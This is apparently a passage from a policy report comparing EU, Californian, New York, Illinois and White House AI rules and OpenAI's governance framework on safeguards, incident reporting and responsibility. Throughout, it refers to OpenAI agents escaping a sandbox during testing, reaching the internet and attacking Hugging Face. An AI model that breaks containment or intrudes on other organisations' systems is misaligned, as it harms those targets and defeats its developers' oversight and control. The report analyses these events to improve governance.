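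| Law or commitment | Failure pathways | Safeguards | Evidence of performance | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Yes, as risk scenarios | Yes | Yes, including outside testing | The developer allocates responsibility internally |
| California's SB 53 | Only a description of how the developer assesses catastrophic risk | Yes, in a published framework | In part: how the developer judges whether safeguards are adequate | Internal governance, but no owner for each barrier |
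| New York's RAISE Act | Much as in California | Yes, in a published framework | In part, as in California, plus incident reports | The developer as a company |
| Illinois's SB 315 | As far as the audit covers them | As far as the audit covers them | Yes, if auditors test barriers as well as reading documents | An auditor checks barriers but doesn't own them |
| White House accord | No, only areas of risk | Yes | Yes, from an internal team and an outside auditor | A board committee oversees repairs |
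| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Yes, as risk scenarios and threat models | Yes | Yes, but with no pass mark for each barrier | Two legal entities, for compliance |

**European Union.** Developers can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, as saying that developers of very capable models must use outside experts to test them. They must also monitor the models once they are on the market and report incidents.

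California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. In both states, developers largely choose their own safeguards, so a company could comply by following a framework that sets a low standard.

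Audits, the distinctive part of SB 315, could help with this, but their value depends on what auditors do. An auditor learns much more about the payment hold by planting twenty false refunds than by confirming that the retailer has a written procedure for it. California legislators have also passed bills on the auditors themselves. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, announced OpenAI's support for two, SB 813 on designating qualified assessors and AB 1405 on auditors' independence. Both were awaiting the governor's decision in September.

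President Trump and executives of six AI companies signed the White House accord, a voluntary agreement, on 29 September 2026. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers: controls inside the company, an internal team that checks whether they work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that makes sure problems get fixed. This comes close to calling for evidence that safeguards work, but the accord has no common testing method, and each company can choose its own auditor. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that Trump described the approach as "self-policing".

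OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to meet its obligations under California's SB 53 and the EU code. Under the framework, OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with SB 53, and OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for complying with the code. The Irish company's directors oversee the risks for EU purposes. A regulator therefore knows which company to question, but an engineer who sees an alarming alert can't find out from the framework who may stop a test.

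The framework usefully requires OpenAI, when it accepts a risk, to write down why and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. OpenAI must also reassess the framework at least once a year. The framework lists sandboxes with restricted outgoing connections among its safeguards, but it doesn't specify how often they may fail or how often OpenAI must test them. The risk assessment process applies to models that OpenAI has released, and to internal use only in some cases, where a model might get round oversight.

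Federal law could limit how states regulate AI. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would bar state obligations on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. One of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, published an outline on 19 November that would keep state laws that give more protection. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators want a legal duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models. Their draft would also override state AI laws.

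Another House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would create something like a national stop-work authority. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), companies would have to keep the ability to shut down their largest systems, and the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown. A company that defied an emergency order could face penalties of $20 million a day.

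### Gaps in incident reporting

The attack on Hugging Face is a useful test of these rules because it was serious and began inside a developer's evaluation. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published in September 2026 by the research organisation GovAI, reports that Californian officials did not consider the attack serious enough to require a report. One kind of critical safety incident under SB 53 is a loss of control that causes death or injury, but nobody was hurt in this attack.

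OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but GovAI points out that EU rules don't require an independent investigation or make developers share what they learn with the rest of the industry. Virkkunen said in November that the companies had sent incident reports, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. The Commission then asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models were involved and how the companies had changed their practices, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*.

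*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers also disagree about whether the AI Act covers these events. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, from early December, explains that the Act has exemptions for research. Unnamed people told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, and that the Commission planned formal proceedings in December or January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests for information. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of a company's yearly sales.

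The Kill Switch Act was written soon after the attack on Hugging Face, but it could miss the next such attack. It covers systems that a company offers to others, and excludes incidents during red-teaming or other structured testing. The Hugging Face attack began in a structured test, and most of the agents ran on an unreleased model. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) draws on nuclear power and aviation to argue for mandatory reporting, but only after deployment, so it could also miss such an attack.

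GovAI recommends that incident reporting cover training, evaluation and internal use. It also wants developers to report *near misses*, which *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines as events that could have caused harm but did not. These reports would help correct a bias in published incidents, which rarely include cases where a barrier worked.

But a very broad definition would give the regulator more reports than it could handle. The retailer's gateway alone might block hundreds of forbidden requests a year. One possible threshold is any event that gets past all but one of the barriers on its pathway. If a pathway had four barriers, the company would report an attack that only the last one stopped, but would just keep its own record of an attack that the first one stopped.

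Lehane proposes a narrower duty. If a model gets round another organisation's security without permission and gains significant access to its systems, the developer would have to warn that organisation promptly, even if the model was only in testing. This duty would have covered the attack on Hugging Face, but not an agent that escaped its sandbox and found nothing to attack. OpenAI's agents reached the internet in May, more than six weeks before the attack, so a duty to report the escape itself could have prompted outsiders to ask questions in time.

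GovAI's other recommendations cover what happens after a report. Developers would have to preserve specified data, make agents easier to trace to their operators, and plan repairs that someone then checks. Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was behind it, which shows why tracing matters. Serious cases would also get an independent investigation.

### The dispute over blame

When an investigator traces a failure barrier by barrier, the last person on the pathway often looks most at fault. The retailer's clerk approved the false refund, and an engineer left the monitor off. The bow-tie diagram doesn't show the manager who set the release date or the director who refused to pay for a second clerk.

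Critics of this approach prefer methods that include such decisions from the start. One is Jens Rasmussen's AcciMap, a diagram with the immediate events at the bottom, company decisions above them, and government and regulation at the top. Investigators then draw the connections between levels. For the stolen refund, a line would run from the release date down to the engineer's haste and the silent monitor.

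The opposite danger is spreading responsibility so widely that nobody has any. Everyone at the retailer would agree that the database cut-off matters, yet nobody has tested it in two years. An investigator who concludes that "the organisation" failed may be right, but a particular person still needs to be responsible for scheduling the test.

Part of the disagreement comes from using one word for different things. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart separated several meanings of "responsible" in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), and three of them are useful here:

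- **Causal responsibility** belongs to everyone whose action or omission contributed to the harm. For the stolen refund, that includes the fraudster, the engineer, the clerk and the manager who set the release date.
- **Role responsibility** comes from a job. The head of security had to keep the monitor working, whoever switched it off.
- **Legal responsibility** means having to answer under the law. If the agent had leaked customer records, the company would answer to the data protection regulator, whichever employee had made the mistake.

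An AI agent can be one cause of a failure, but it has no job and no legal standing. Saying that "the agent did it" therefore doesn't establish who was responsible in their role or under the law.

The three questions can also have different answers in the same case. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI was responsible for keeping the agents isolated. Its legal responsibility is less settled because lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has subpoenaed the company. ITWeb quotes him as saying that developers have a "moral and legal responsibility" to make sure their models don't carry out cyberattacks, including during testing.

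Barrier ownership is a role responsibility, and a named owner is not necessarily to blame if something goes wrong. But the owner must speak up when the barrier falls below its standard. Suppose the head of security asks for £15,000 to retest the monitor on the new model, and the operations director refuses because the test would delay the launch. The retailer should record the request, the refusal and the director's name beside the monitor's entry. The director has then accepted the risk, and anyone who later investigates a failure of the monitor will see that decision.

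This record works only if owners can refuse the role when they lack the means to carry it out. Otherwise, a company could make a junior engineer with no budget and no power to stop the agent the owner of every barrier, then blame that engineer when one fails.

People also disagree about punishment. Arthur Goldstuck, who runs a South African technology research company, told ITWeb that only serious consequences such as jail will work. GovAI suggests trying *safe harbour* arrangements, which would give developers some legal protection for reporting early and candidly. Fear of punishment may make a company spend more on its barriers, but it may also make staff keep quiet about a monitor they found switched off. Which effect is stronger probably depends on who faces the penalty, since a fine on the company gives directors a reason to pay for tests, while a threat to engineers mainly discourages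 them from reporting.

The two proposals could work together if the protection covered the report but not what the developer did next. A developer that promptly reported an AI system's escape from its sandbox would not be penalized for reporting it. If the developer then restarted the same test without fixing the fault and the system escaped again, it would have no protection for the second escape.
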